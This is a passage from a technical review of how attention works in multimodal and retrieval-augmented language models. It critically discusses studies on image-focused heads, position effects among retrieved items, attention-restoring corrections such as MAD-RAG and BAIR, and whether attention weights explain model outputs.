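Using attention to choose which features to keep beat choosing at random on every test. In the examples Lee and colleagues show, this trimming preserved lettering and everyday objects. But keeping every second feature did slightly better than using attention on SEED-Bench and only slightly worse on the other tests. Attention therefore adds some information about which features matter, though less than the comparison with random trimming suggests.

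None of these tests separates useful features from sinks, because keeping over 40% of the image probably keeps both. A better test would remove only the few features that receive the most attention. If these are sinks with short value vectors, the answers should hardly change, as long as the heads can attend to something else that has little effect on the output.

### A few heads that find the relevant part of the image

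Some heads locate objects precisely. In *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) searched ten models for heads that attend to the object a sentence describes. To qualify, a head had to direct a large share of the last text token's attention to the image (at least 0.24 on average in LLaVA-1.5-7B), and that attention had to fall on patches that lie together.

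To measure the second, they marked every patch with above-average attention and grouped neighbouring marked patches into regions. If region $n$ contains $|C_n|$ patches, the spatial entropy is:

$$H_{\text{spatial}} = -\sum_n P_n \ln P_n, \qquad P_n = \frac{|C_n|}{\sum_m |C_m|}$$

A single region gives 0, three regions of eight, one and one patches give 0.64, and ten separate patches give 2.30. The sparsity index ignores position, so it would not distinguish ten adjacent patches from ten scattered ones.

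Kang and colleagues ranked the heads by how often each was among the ten with the lowest spatial entropy, over 1,000 examples. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the top two were heads 24 and 13 in layer 14, about 44% of the way through the model. The combined attention maps of three heads, 0.3% of the total, located 86.5% of the objects in RefCOCO, a standard test. Shikra-7B and Ferret-7B, two models of similar size trained specifically to locate objects, scored 87.0% and 87.5%. The best earlier method without such training scored 65.0%.

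The three heads contain enough information to locate an object. *Mechanistic Insights into Functional Sparsity in Multimodal LLMs via CoRe Heads* (Sun, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether newer models depend on such heads to answer questions. It scores each head by its attention from the question to the image region that holds the answer, adapting the query-focused score for text. Masking the highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-OneVision substantially reduced the models' performance on long documents with images, while masking the lowest-scoring heads had little effect. Masking random heads from the same layers would be a stricter comparison.

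Many of the same heads were important for different kinds of image. In Qwen3-VL-4B, about 30 of the roughly 58 heads in the top 5% were the same on all four of the paper's datasets, which cover photographs, videos and documents. Four unrelated lists of 58 heads, drawn from the model's 1,152, would almost never share even one. Most of the high-scoring heads were in layers 13 to 24, about 36% to 67% of the way through the model.

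*SparseMM* (2025) also found few "visual heads", fewer than 5% of all heads in models built on Vicuna, Qwen2 and other language models. *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (2024) examined nine models and reported that such heads cluster in particular layers, whereas text retrieval heads are spread more widely.

The number of heads that count as focused on the image depends on the definition. Yang and colleagues select any head whose attention to the image is more than one standard deviation above its layer's average. That rule would select some heads in almost any layer, even one where all the heads behave much alike. The three heads identified by Kang and colleagues and the 30 identified by Sun and colleagues are more informative because separate tests showed what those heads can do.

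### Results in newer models

Much of this evidence comes from LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model that uses a fixed, fairly small number of image tokens. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (*What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, 2026) repeated the knockout test on the 64-layer Qwen2.5-VL-32B. They blocked the image from a chosen layer onwards and asked the model to count objects.

When the model answered immediately, blocking attention from the question to the image reduced accuracy, but blocking attention from the answer to the image did not. This newer and larger model therefore also passes information from the image through the question to the answer. The depth at which the model stopped needing the image depended on the task. For photographs, blocking reduced accuracy only if it began before about layer 24, numbered from 0 (39% of the depth). For artificial scenes in which the model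 had to count objects of one colour, the cutoff was about layer 44 (70%).

When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, it still needed the image while writing. On the artificial scenes, blocking the image after 32 tokens caused about two-thirds as much loss as blocking it at the start, but blocking it after 64 tokens caused little. InternVL3-14B showed several of the same patterns. Osaka and colleagues warn that a fall in attention to the image does not mean that blocking it would do less harm, and that if blocking causes no loss, the model may still be getting the information by another route.

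The finding that models need only a few image tokens holds less consistently across models. VisiPruner's full method removes nearly all attention to the image in early and late layers and keeps about ten image tokens in the layers between. On GQA, it lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's score only from 62.4 to 62.2, but lowered InternVL2.5-8B's from 63.6 to 58.8. Qwen2-VL-7B's score fell more on TextVQA, from 76.9 to 74.4, perhaps because reading small lettering requires more of the image.

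InternVL is also the exception in Sun and colleagues' study of heads. Qwen3-VL has a small group of high-scoring heads, which in the 32B version are concentrated in layers 44 to 56, roughly 70% to 88% of the depth. In InternVL3.5, high-scoring heads are numerous and spread through nearly the whole model. Sun and colleagues suggest that InternVL's large image encoder aligns images with language before they reach the decoder, so more layers can use them. This explanation remains untested because the models they compared also differ in training.

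## Attention across several retrieved images and passages

Most experiments on attention to images give the model a single picture, but a retrieval system usually returns several items, often both pictures and text. Perhaps only one contains the answer. The items share the model's attention, and an item's position in the prompt can affect how much it influences the answer. *Who is in the Spotlight* studies this effect in multimodal retrieval, measuring both accuracy and attention.

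### Correct evidence first, in the middle or last

The study gives each model three items, one of which contains the answer, and moves that item between first, middle and last place. The text task uses passages from MS MARCO, a collection of search queries, and the two wrong passages are on the same topic as the right one. The image task uses charts from ChartQA. The mixed task uses pictures paired with paragraphs from the VEGA dataset, and the wrong pairs are unrelated and chosen at random.

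The researchers ran each test ten times on three open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. Standard deviations were between 0.7 and 1.4 points.

| Task | Place of the correct item | MiniCPM-V 2.6 | Qwen2-VL-7B | Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | First | 53.2 | 41.8 | 32.0 | 50.8 |
| | Middle | 49.6 | 38.1 | 29.9 | 45.1 |
| | Last | 50.8 | 38.8 | 31.0 | 46.8 |
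| | *Best minus worst* | 3.6 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| Charts | First | 59.1 | 48.6 | 22.6 | 73.3 |
| | Middle | 55.1 | 47.9 | 21.0 | 70.6 |
| | Last | 55.9 | 51.1 | 20.2 | 81.3 |
| | *Best minus worst* | 4.1 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 10.7 |
| Mixed | First | 50.6 | 38.9 | 25.0 | 75.6 |
| | Middle | 46.0 | 35.4 | 22.7 | 70.2 |
| | Last | 46.7 | 39.2 | 22.0 | 74.6 |
| | *Best minus worst* | 4.6 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 5.4 |

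The paper describes these results as a consistent U-shape, with high accuracy when the evidence comes first or last and low accuracy when it is in the middle. Ten of the 12 cases fit. In the other two, Llama on charts and on mixed items, accuracy fell from first to middle and again, by less than one point, from middle to last. The second drop could be chance, but there is no sign of the recovery that a U-shape requires. In all 12 cases, accuracy was higher with the evidence first than with it in the middle.

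The paper also concludes that mixing text and images makes position matter more. The results for MiniCPM and Llama support this, but position affects Qwen2-VL almost as much with text alone as with mixed items, and it affects GPT-4o slightly less with mixed items. The tasks differ in their questions and in how closely the wrong items resemble the right one, so even a consistent difference wouldn't show that mixing caused it. A fairer test would present the same facts as text in one prompt and as charts in another.

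### Position effects with up to 20 items

To measure how much position matters, the paper defines a position sensitivity index. It is the average accuracy over the $p$ best places for the correct item, minus the average over the $p$ worst. If $a_1, \dots, a_k$ are the accuracies for all $k$ places, sorted from highest to lowest, then:

$$\mathrm{PSI}_p = \frac{(a_1 + \dots + a_p) - (a_{k-p+1} + \dots + a_k)}{p}$$

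With $p = 1$, this is the best-minus-worst figure in the table above. The researchers then increased the number of charts from 3 to 20 and tried the correct chart in every position. The next table gives the index in percentage points.

| Charts in the prompt | MiniCPM-V 2.6 | Qwen2-VL-7B | Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 10.7 |
| 5 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 11.3 |
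| 10 | 9.4 | 11.4 | 9.7 | 11.9 |
| 15 | 10.8 | 13.4 | 10.5 | 13.7 |
| 20 | 11.9 | 13.7 | 11.8 | 15.2 |

The index rises in every model, mainly because accuracy falls when the correct chart is in the middle. It would rise somewhat even if position had no effect, because the gap between the highest and lowest of 20 noisy averages tends to be larger than the gap among three. With a standard deviation of one point per run, chance alone would give a gap of about half a point for three positions and just over one point for 20. The measured increases are much larger, except in GPT-4o, which already had a large gap with three charts.

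The paper fits a straight line to the index against the logarithm of the number of charts, $k$. For Llama, with the index as a fraction, it reports:

$$\mathrm{PSI} = 0.035 \ln k + 0.010, \qquad R^2 = 0.986$$

For three charts, this line gives 0.048, twice the 0.024 in the table, but it fits well for five or more charts. A line fitted to all five of Llama's values has a slope of about 0.047 and an $R^2$ of 0.96. The paper also reports slopes between 0.030 and 0.040 for all four models, but the table's values give slopes from about 0.022 for GPT-4o to 0.061 for Qwen2-VL. The index therefore grows with the number of charts, at a decreasing rate, but the evidence for a logarithmic law common to all four models is weak.

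### Why models lose evidence in the middle

Nelson Liu and colleagues named this effect "lost in the middle" in a study of long text prompts. Jung and Wang summarise an explanation with two opposing tendencies. Causal masking, which lets tokens attend only to earlier ones, favours the beginning. If three passages precede a question, tokens in the second passage, the third passage and the question can all draw on the first passage, but only those in the question can draw on the third, so information from the first passage has more routes to the answer. Many models also encode position in a way that tends to weaken the match between a query and a distant key, which favours the end. Passages in the middle benefit less from either tendency.

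The balance between these tendencies can differ between models, which would explain why Llama does best when the evidence is at the start and GPT-4o does best on charts when it is at the end. The loss may also occur after the model has attended to the evidence. In the needle tests for AttentionRetriever, as many heads attended to a sentence in the middle of a document as to one near either end.

Jung and Wang found that MedGemma-4B and CheXagent-8B, two medical models that write reports on chest X-rays, draw most on the end of retrieved text. They gave the models a retrieved report and compared the wording of the answers with each part of that report. The overlap was greatest with the last part, whereas answers written without the report overlapped about equally with every part. The models were also more accurate when the key evidence appeared only in the last fifth of the retrieved text.

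They conclude that many correct answers are coincidences, because the model copies from the end of the report, where the right information happens to be. But radiology reports usually end with the radiologist's impressions, and the prompt asked for the "primary impressions", so a model that used the whole report well would also copy mostly from the end. Moving the same sentences to different places within the report would separate the effect of position from that of content.

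### What the index at three layers shows

*Who is in the Spotlight* also looks for the layers where text and images interact most by calculating the sparsity index for attention from important words to image patches. A higher value means attention on fewer patches. The table shows the three layers the paper reports, with layer numbers starting at 0.

| Model | Layer 3 | Layer 14 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
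| Qwen2-VL-7B, 28 layers | 0.42 (14% of depth) | 0.72 (54%) | 0.68 (89%) |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, 40 layers | 0.45 (10%) | 0.75 (38%) | 0.70 (63%) |

The Qwen2-VL values are easier to interpret as numbers of patches. The paper resizes every image to 616 by 644 pixels and divides it into 506 patches of 28 by 28 pixels. An index of 0.42 corresponds to attention spread evenly over about 37 patches, 0.72 to about 6, and 0.68 to about 7.

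The paper hypothesises from this pattern that layers 0 to 11 of Qwen2-VL mainly process text and images separately, layers 12 to 19 combine them, and layers 20 to 27 mainly reason in text. Three values are too few to locate those boundaries, and the difference between layers 14 and 24, about one patch, is too small to suggest that they function differently. Concentrated attention also doesn't show that a layer is combining text and images, since a few image sinks could produce the same index. The researchers didn't block attention at any layer to see whether the answers changed.

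The Llama values have a more basic problem, because there should be no image attention map to measure at layers 14 and 24. The text can attend to image patches only at cross-attention layers, and the model's configuration on Hugging Face places these at every fifth layer from layer 3 onwards (3, 8, 13, 18, 23 and so on).

If layers are counted from 1, layers 14 and 24 are cross-attention layers but layer 3 is not. The three layers are 11 and 10 layers apart, so no regular spacing wider than one layer can include them all. The paper also describes extracting attention from layers 0 to 27 in both models, although another configuration on Hugging Face lists 40 layers for Llama.

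The values for layers 14 and 24 may describe attention among text tokens. In an example from Hugging Face's documentation, a photograph and the start of a sentence take up only 13 positions, because a single placeholder stands for the whole photograph. At a text-only layer, a strong sink at the first token would produce a high index unrelated to the picture. Alternatively, the researchers may have used the nearest cross-attention layers, 13 and 23. But Lee and colleagues found that attention patterns changed little from one cross-attention layer to the next, so a rise from 0.45 to 0.75 would be surprising if all three values came from such layers.

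The patch grid doesn't match Llama either. Llama's image encoder divides each tile into 40 by 40 patches and adds one more feature, for a total of 1,601. Since the index depends on the number of patches, similar scores for Qwen2-VL and Llama wouldn't mean that their attention was equally concentrated, so the Llama row is weak evidence for the pattern in Qwen2-VL.

The paper's heatmaps show layer 14 because the index was highest there. In one example, the question is about youth unemployment in Lebanon in 2020, and one of the three charts contains the answer. The model attends to the relevant numbers and axis titles wherever that chart appears, but most strongly when it comes first and least when it is in the middle.

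Neither model's accuracy on charts follows that order. Qwen2-VL is most accurate when the correct chart comes last, and Llama is least accurate when it does. A better test would measure the attention mass on each of the three charts for every question, then check whether it predicts which questions the model gets wrong.

### Testing the middle layers by blocking them

Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, provide the kind of causal evidence missing from the heatmap study, although with one image at a time. In one intervention, they blocked attention from text to image tokens in a range of layers. In the other, they also kept the image tokens from changing in those layers by copying their vectors from the start of the range to the end.

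The second intervention, applied to five layers at a time, did the most damage around layer 8 in LLaVA-1.5-7B (roughly 25% of the depth), layer 12 in InternVL2-8B (38%) and layer 16 in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B (45%). It had little effect near the beginning or end of the network.

In LLaVA-OneVision, blocking attention to the image in layers 6 to 12 did not harm performance, but blocking it and also keeping the image tokens from changing harmed performance a lot. Those layers evidently process the image on its own before the text uses it, which supports the idea that models in general have a separate stage for processing images. But LLaVA-1.5-7B seems to have no such stage, because the two interventions began to harm its performance at about the same depth. The boundaries proposed for Qwen2-VL therefore may not apply to other models.

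Palacios and colleagues also tested the 90B version of Llama-3.2-Vision, which has 100 layers, 20 of which are cross-attention layers. They switched off some of the cross-attention layers and compared the results with those of the complete model.

| Active cross-attention layers | Multiple choice | Open questions | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those between layers 10 and 65 | 108.5% | 96.8% | 103.5% |
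| Only the others | 34.0% | 45.0% | 39.5% |
| Those between layers 15 and 65 | 104.1% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Only the others | 38.4% | 48.0% | 44.6% |

The 90B model did as well overall with the 11 cross-attention layers between 10 and 65 as with all 20. The other nine were of little use on their own, and with only those the model kept 39.5% of its score. Without an image, seven other models in the study kept about 41% to 52% of their average score on a wider set of tests, so the 90B model may have been getting almost nothing from the picture through those nine layers.

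This is much stronger evidence for the middle of the network than an index measured at three layers. It still doesn't show how the model chooses among several retrieved images. Showing that would require blocking each image separately while changing its place in the prompt.

### How retrieved text takes attention from an image

When text and images share one token sequence, they also share a softmax. Adding a passage therefore reduces the attention mass on an image even if the model finds the image just as relevant as before. For one head, let $V$ be the sum of the exponentiated scores of the image tokens and $T$ the same sum for the text tokens. The mass on the image is:

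$$M = \frac{V}{V + T}$$

If $V$ is 2 and $T$ is 8, the image receives 0.20 of the attention. If a retrieved passage raises $T$ to 18, the image's share falls to 0.10. This drop is to be expected from a longer prompt and isn't evidence that the passage has distracted the model.

In Llama-3.2-Vision, retrieved text can't reduce attention to images in this way, because the two never share a softmax. The images still compete with one another for attention, and a mask determines which ones each word can attend to. In PyTorch's *VisionCrossAttentionMask*, text can attend to the image before it until another image appears. If several images appear in a row, all the text after them can attend to the whole group. The model's Hugging Face processing code follows the same rule.

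Suppose a retrieval system returns three charts. If they appear together before the question, the question can attend to all of them. If a paragraph follows each chart, the question can attend directly only to the last chart, and information from the first two must come through the paragraphs. This mask should favour the last image in a prompt that alternates images and text, yet Llama did worst on the mixed task when the correct pair came last. Either the prompts had a different layout or some other bias outweighed the mask's effect.

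Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When RAG Hurts*, measured the image's share of attention with and without retrieved text in the same sequence. They used questions from OK-VQA, which require both a picture and outside knowledge, and chose passages that were relevant or contained the answer. Adding this text reduced the image's share by 12.1% to 41.1%, depending on the model. An image that had received 0.20 of the attention would then receive between 0.12 and 0.18.

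They took these measurements at the last layer, which is a poor place to look for the cause of a wrong answer. Removing the image from the last few layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of the models they studied, barely changes its answers. The fall might also occur in layers that matter more, but a measurement at the last layer can't show whether it does.

Zhao and colleagues also report that, with retrieved text, attention shifts from the relevant objects in the picture to the background. They found this by removing the sinks and comparing heatmaps from heads that focus on the image. This shift may matter more than the fall in attention mass, but the evidence comes from individual examples.

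Jung and Wang measure the same problem more generally. At the last prompt token, retrieved text reduced both the attention mass on the image and the sharpness of that attention (the sparsity index). The fall in sharpness is more informative, because adding text to the softmax would by itself reduce every image weight by the same proportion and leave the sharpness unchanged. The fall therefore means that the text also changed the query, which changed how the model distributes attention within the image.

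However, the values were statistically indistinguishable between successful answers and cases where retrieval had turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Jung and Wang take this as a sign that even the successes don't depend on the visual input. It is also a problem for their own explanation, because if attention to the image falls just as much when the answer is right, the fall can't explain why some answers go wrong. The fall may make the model more vulnerable to bad text, while something else determines which answers fail.

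### Repeating the question

Zhao and colleagues developed a correction called MAD-RAG. The usual prompt in their tests has the image first, then the question, then the passages. The question tokens can't attend to the passages, which come later. MAD-RAG repeats the question after the passages, so one copy draws on the image alone and the other can draw on everything. At each layer, it then mixes the attention outputs $O$ of the two copies:

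$$\hat O(Q_C) = \alpha\, O(Q_I) + (1-\alpha)\, O(Q_C)$$

Here $Q_I$ is the copy after the image, $Q_C$ is the copy after the passages, and $\alpha$ is normally 0.5.

MAD-RAG raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on three tests that require outside knowledge, by 4.8 percentage points on OK-VQA, 9.2 on Encyclopedic VQA and 6.2 on InfoSeek. The gains for Qwen2.5-VL-7B were 1.1, 1.1 and 2.7 points. MAD-RAG also corrected about 75% of the OK-VQA answers that LLaVA had got right without retrieval and wrong with it. Some of those answers would probably have changed back after any alteration to the prompt, because the group includes only answers that were wrong with retrieval.

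A test of the separate parts on OK-VQA shows where the improvement came from.

| Order of the prompt | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Image, question, passages | 65.46 | 63.80 |
| Image, passages, question | 68.17 | 61.92 |
| Image, question, passages, question | 69.65 | 63.85 |
| The same, with attention mixing | 70.22 | 64.91 |

Repeating the question accounts for 4.19 of the 4.76 points LLaVA gained. Repetition changes attention, but it also puts a copy of the question next to the answer, where its tokens can attend to the passages. The gain therefore doesn't show that lost attention to the image caused the errors. Almost all of Qwen2.5-VL's improvement came from mixing, but that improvement was only about one point.

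The depth of the mixing made little difference. In LLaVA, mixing only in the early, middle or late layers gave 70.23%, 69.87% and 70.10%, respectively. If the errors came from a loss of image information in the middle layers, mixing there should have helped most.

Taking attention away from the image can also help. ALFAR, an earlier method, does this on the assumption that models attend too little to retrieved text. It also adjusts the output probabilities. On InfoSeek, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 45.7% to 48.1%, close to MAD-RAG's 48.4%. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, it lowered accuracy from 44.0% to 38.7%, so no single direction of change is right for every model.

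### Restoring attention to the image

Jung and Wang's correction, BAIR, leaves the prompt unchanged, so it is a more direct test. It first runs the model without the retrieved text and records the mass and sharpness of attention to the image in every head. It then runs the full prompt and adjusts the scores at the last prompt token. After restoring the sharpness, it adds the same amount $\delta$ to every image score to restore the original mass $M$:

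$$\delta = \ln\frac{M}{1-M} + \ln T - \ln V$$

In the earlier example, where a passage raised $T$ from 8 to 18, $\delta$ is about 0.81. This raises $V$ from 2 to 4.5, and the image's share returns to 4.5/22.5, or 0.20. A separate setting controls how much of this correction BAIR applies. BAIR also lowers above-average scores for text near the beginning or end of the prompt.

Jung and Wang tested BAIR on X-ray reports, satellite images and stories about people at work. For the stories, the retrieved text was a gender-neutral description of the person's job, and the model had to choose pronouns that matched the picture. The table compares BAIR with two methods that change only how text is handled. MS-PoE adjusts how the model encodes position, and LongLLMLingua shortens the retrieved passages. Scores are in per cent.

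| Model | Task | No retrieval | Retrieval | BAIR | MS-PoE | LongLLMLingua |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | X-rays | 63.8 | 66.3 | 68.3 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| CheXagent-8B | X-rays | 65.5 | 64.6 | 66.2 | 66.5 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Stories | 84.9 | 84.3 | 88.6 | 82.0 | 84.4 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | Stories | 90.2 | 90.9 | 91.0 | 91.8 | 87.8 |
| SkySenseGPT-7B | Satellite images | 68.9 | 65.7 | 66.3 | 65.4 | 70.0 |
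| EarthDial | Satellite images | 93.1 | 91.3 | 91.7 | 94.7 | 94.4 |

(The paper labels the Qwen2.5-VL model 7B in its main results and 3B in its appendix.)

A small change in average accuracy can hide many changes in individual answers. Retrieval corrected 45% of SkySenseGPT's wrong answers but made 25% of its right answers wrong. Accuracy fell by three points because the model started with more right answers than wrong ones. With BAIR, retrieval made 24% of the right answers wrong.

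BAIR improved on ordinary retrieval in all six cases, although the gain for DeepSeek-VL was only 0.1 points. Because BAIR changes only attention scores, its results are better evidence than MAD-RAG's that attention affects the answers. They don't show that restoring attention to the image caused the improvement, because giving the image more weight also gives the text less, and BAIR further reduces the weight of text at the ends. In the story task, the text contained nothing about the person's gender, so any method that weakened the text's influence might have helped. Qwen2.5-VL did better with BAIR than with no retrieval, so the correction did more than undo the harm from the text.

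In four of the six cases, the better of the two text-only methods beat BAIR. The difference is too small to matter for CheXagent, but it is three points or more for the satellite models. LongLLMLingua may help indirectly by shortening the passage, which leaves a larger share of attention for the image. That can't explain the results for MS-PoE, which keeps the passage at full length. Jung and Wang report that such methods don't restore the mass or sharpness of attention to the image, yet MS-PoE raised EarthDial's accuracy from 91.3% to 94.7%. Some errors after retrieval evidently come from how the model handles the text.

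Jung and Wang also tested the two parts of BAIR separately on MedGemma. Lowering the scores of text at the ends corrected more wrong answers, while restoring attention to the image turned fewer right answers wrong. Applying half of the image correction worked better than fully restoring the attention pattern the model has without retrieval. This makes sense because the model needs to attend to the passage to learn from it.

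A stronger test would replace the retrieved passage with irrelevant text of the same length. This would reduce the image's share of attention without adding a plausible wrong answer. If accuracy fell as much as with the real passage, competition for attention would be a good explanation. If it hardly changed, the passage's content would be the more likely cause. Another control would return the lost attention to random image patches, to test whether the model needs more attention on the relevant part of the image or just less on the text.

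Less attention to the image isn't always a fault. Zhao and colleagues examined answers that were correct with ordinary retrieval but wrong with MAD-RAG. The model often hadn't focused on the relevant part of the picture even without retrieved text, so MAD-RAG restored attention that was poorly placed. In their examples with the picture removed, the model still answered correctly from the passage and attended most to the words that supported the answer.

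## Whether attention explains an answer or a chain of reasoning

A heatmap that highlights "Paris" in the second passage gives a plausible explanation of why the model answered "Paris" to the Olympic question. Most readers will accept it, because a person would look there too. The explanation is faithful only if it matches what caused the output, and a model that learned the answer in training might produce the same heatmap. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether attention weights are faithful explanations, a debate that began with much simpler models than today's decoders.

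### The 2019 dispute

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, set two conditions for a faithful explanation. Attention should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and moving attention to other words should change the prediction. They tested these conditions mainly on BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text forwards and backwards and produce a vector $h_t$ for each word. A single attention layer then averages the vectors, and a last layer turns the average into a prediction. For a yes-or-no task, such as deciding whether a film review is positive:

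$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight on word $t$, $\theta$ is a trained vector, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability.

For the first condition, they ranked the words in each text by attention, gradient and leave-one-out. The gradient measures how strongly the prediction responds to a tiny change in a word's input, and leave-one-out measures how much the prediction changes when the word is removed. The table gives the average Kendall's $\tau$ between the rankings, with a range where the two classes differ. In the last column, a simple encoder that processes each word separately replaces the BiLSTM.

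| Task | Gradient, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradient, simple encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Questions that need two facts (bAbI) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

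A $\tau$ of 0.37 means that two rankings agree on the order of just over two-thirds of word pairs, compared with half by chance. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither gradients nor leave-one-out is a ground truth, and that a long tail of irrelevant words adds noise. But noise should also have reduced the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, which was generally much stronger than attention's agreement with either.

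The results with the simple encoder suggest that the cause is how a BiLSTM mixes information across words. Its vector at "was" can contain information from the whole phrase "what a waste of time", so attention to "was" need not mean that the word itself mattered.

To test the second condition, they shuffled the attention weights 100 times per text without changing anything else. For one negative review, the median change in the predicted probability was only 0.006. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. In the same review, the model had focused on "waste", but a distribution focused on "was" gave the same prediction. For many texts, they found alternatives that barely overlapped with the original weights, with a Jensen-Shannon divergence close to the maximum of 0.693.

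The formula makes such alternatives easy to find, because each word affects the prediction only through one number, $\theta \cdot h_t$. If three words have the values −1, −3 and −5, putting all the attention on the second gives a total of −3, and so does splitting it equally between the first and third. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, and their weights only have to sum to 1 and give the same total, which leaves 177 of them free to vary.

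Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected the argument from alternative weights. A model computes its attention weights with a component trained alongside the rest, whereas Jain and Wallace had made up new weights separately for each text, and no model had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that "existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that the original explanation can still be valid even if another exists.

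They also checked whether the tasks needed attention at all, by training BiLSTMs with equal attention weights on every word. They dropped the two news tasks because F1 fell by less than 0.01, and shuffling attention can't reveal much about a model that does about as well without learned attention.

Their diagnostic test applied the attention weights in a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. If the weights pick out informative words, they should help this network too. The table gives F1 scores.

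| Task | BiLSTM, learned attention | BiLSTM, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, BiLSTM's weights | Simple network, adversarial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Short film reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

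Wiegreffe and Pinter got the adversarial weights by training whole models to copy the original predictions while attending elsewhere. These weights did worse than equal weights on the short and long film reviews. They did well only on the anemia data, where they were also closer to the original weights.

This is good evidence that ordinary training leads attention to informative words. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a word can be informative without being the one the model used. The adversarial model for IMDB scored 0.905, as high as the original, although its attention differed from the original's by an average divergence of 0.615. An accurate model can therefore have a misleading attention map. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on whether an explanation has to be faithful or only plausible, and that their results should worry anyone looking for "one true,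 faithful interpretation".

### What carries over to decoders

The mixing problem applies here too, and it is worse because a decoder mixes tokens again at every layer. According to *LLMs Explain't* (2026), reading attention maps assumes that each position still represents its original token in deep layers and that attention shows the flow of meaningful content. Both assumptions are doubtful by the middle layers.

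The argument about alternative weights partly applies here. Suppose a head's value vectors have 128 numbers and the last token of the 320-token Olympic prompt attends to all 320 positions. To keep the head's output exactly the same, a new set of weights must meet 129 conditions, one for each number in the output and one for the sum of the weights. That leaves at least 191 weights free to vary. But Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies, since the model's queries and keys might never produce most of these patterns.

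One weakness of the 2019 experiments doesn't apply to ordinary decoders. A BiLSTM can often do without attention because it moves information between words by itself. In an ordinary decoder, only attention moves information between positions. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) shows how much this can matter in multiple-choice questions about a text. When the text came first, blocking attention from the answer options to the text lowered accuracy by 26.8% on average. When the options came first, they couldn't attend to the text, and repeating the options after the text raised accuracy by 8.2%.

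The model may need to attend to a passage even if the size of each attention weight is a poor guide to its importance. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, describes a 2019 study by Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith in which removing highly attended tokens often had little effect, while removing tokens with little attention sometimes ruined the prediction. The review concludes that researchers have to intervene in the model to find out what matters.

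### Changing attention in decoders

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested whether more attention to function words helps decoders use earlier text. They counted articles, prepositions and punctuation marks as function words, on the theory that these tokens carry information along a sentence. Their method adds a bias $B(j)$ to the scores before the softmax, in every head and layer:

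$$A'_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} + B(j)\right)$$

$B(j)$ is $\delta$ for a function word and 0 for any other token. With $\delta = 2$, they report that attention to function words five tokens back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in Llama-3.2-1B. The table gives the largest effects in percentage points.

| Model | Random seeds | Overall effect | Largest gain | Largest loss |
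|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | None | 0.33 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | None | – | – |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Mixed | 2.82, at 15 tokens | 1.53, at 40 tokens |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | Harmful | – | 5.03, at 10 tokens |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes what a model does but largely doesn't determine it. Their experiment is too limited to support such a broad conclusion. The largest model has 3.2 billion parameters, and its result comes from only two seeds. Applying the same bias to every head could help some heads and disrupt others. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, although many of the null results are at distances of 40 to 90 tokens. Function words are also not evidence for an answer, so the results don't show what would happen if a model attended more to the passage with the answer.

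The size of the shift is also puzzling. A bias of 2 multiplies a token's weight relative to unbiased tokens by $e^2$, or about 7.4. If all heads behaved alike, a rise of only 16% to 24% would mean that function words already had about 80% of the attention. The starting value for OPT, 0.0113, is the same as the paper's average for all tokens five positions back, so the check may have included words other than function words.

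It is also unclear whether the outcome measures prediction. The paper reports the effects as changes in "degradation", and its only percentage formula for degradation measures how attention falls with distance:

$$\text{Degradation}(d) = \left(1 - \frac{\text{Attention}(d)}{\text{Attention}(5)}\right) \times 100\%$$

If the table uses this formula, it compares one attention measurement with another and doesn't show whether the models' predictions changed.

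A separate experiment did test retrieval. Each prompt contained four facts about people with invented names, and the model succeeded if it ranked the right name above the other three. The table shows the results when the relevant fact was 80 tokens back.

| Model | Fall in attention from 5 to 80 tokens | Correct name ranked first |
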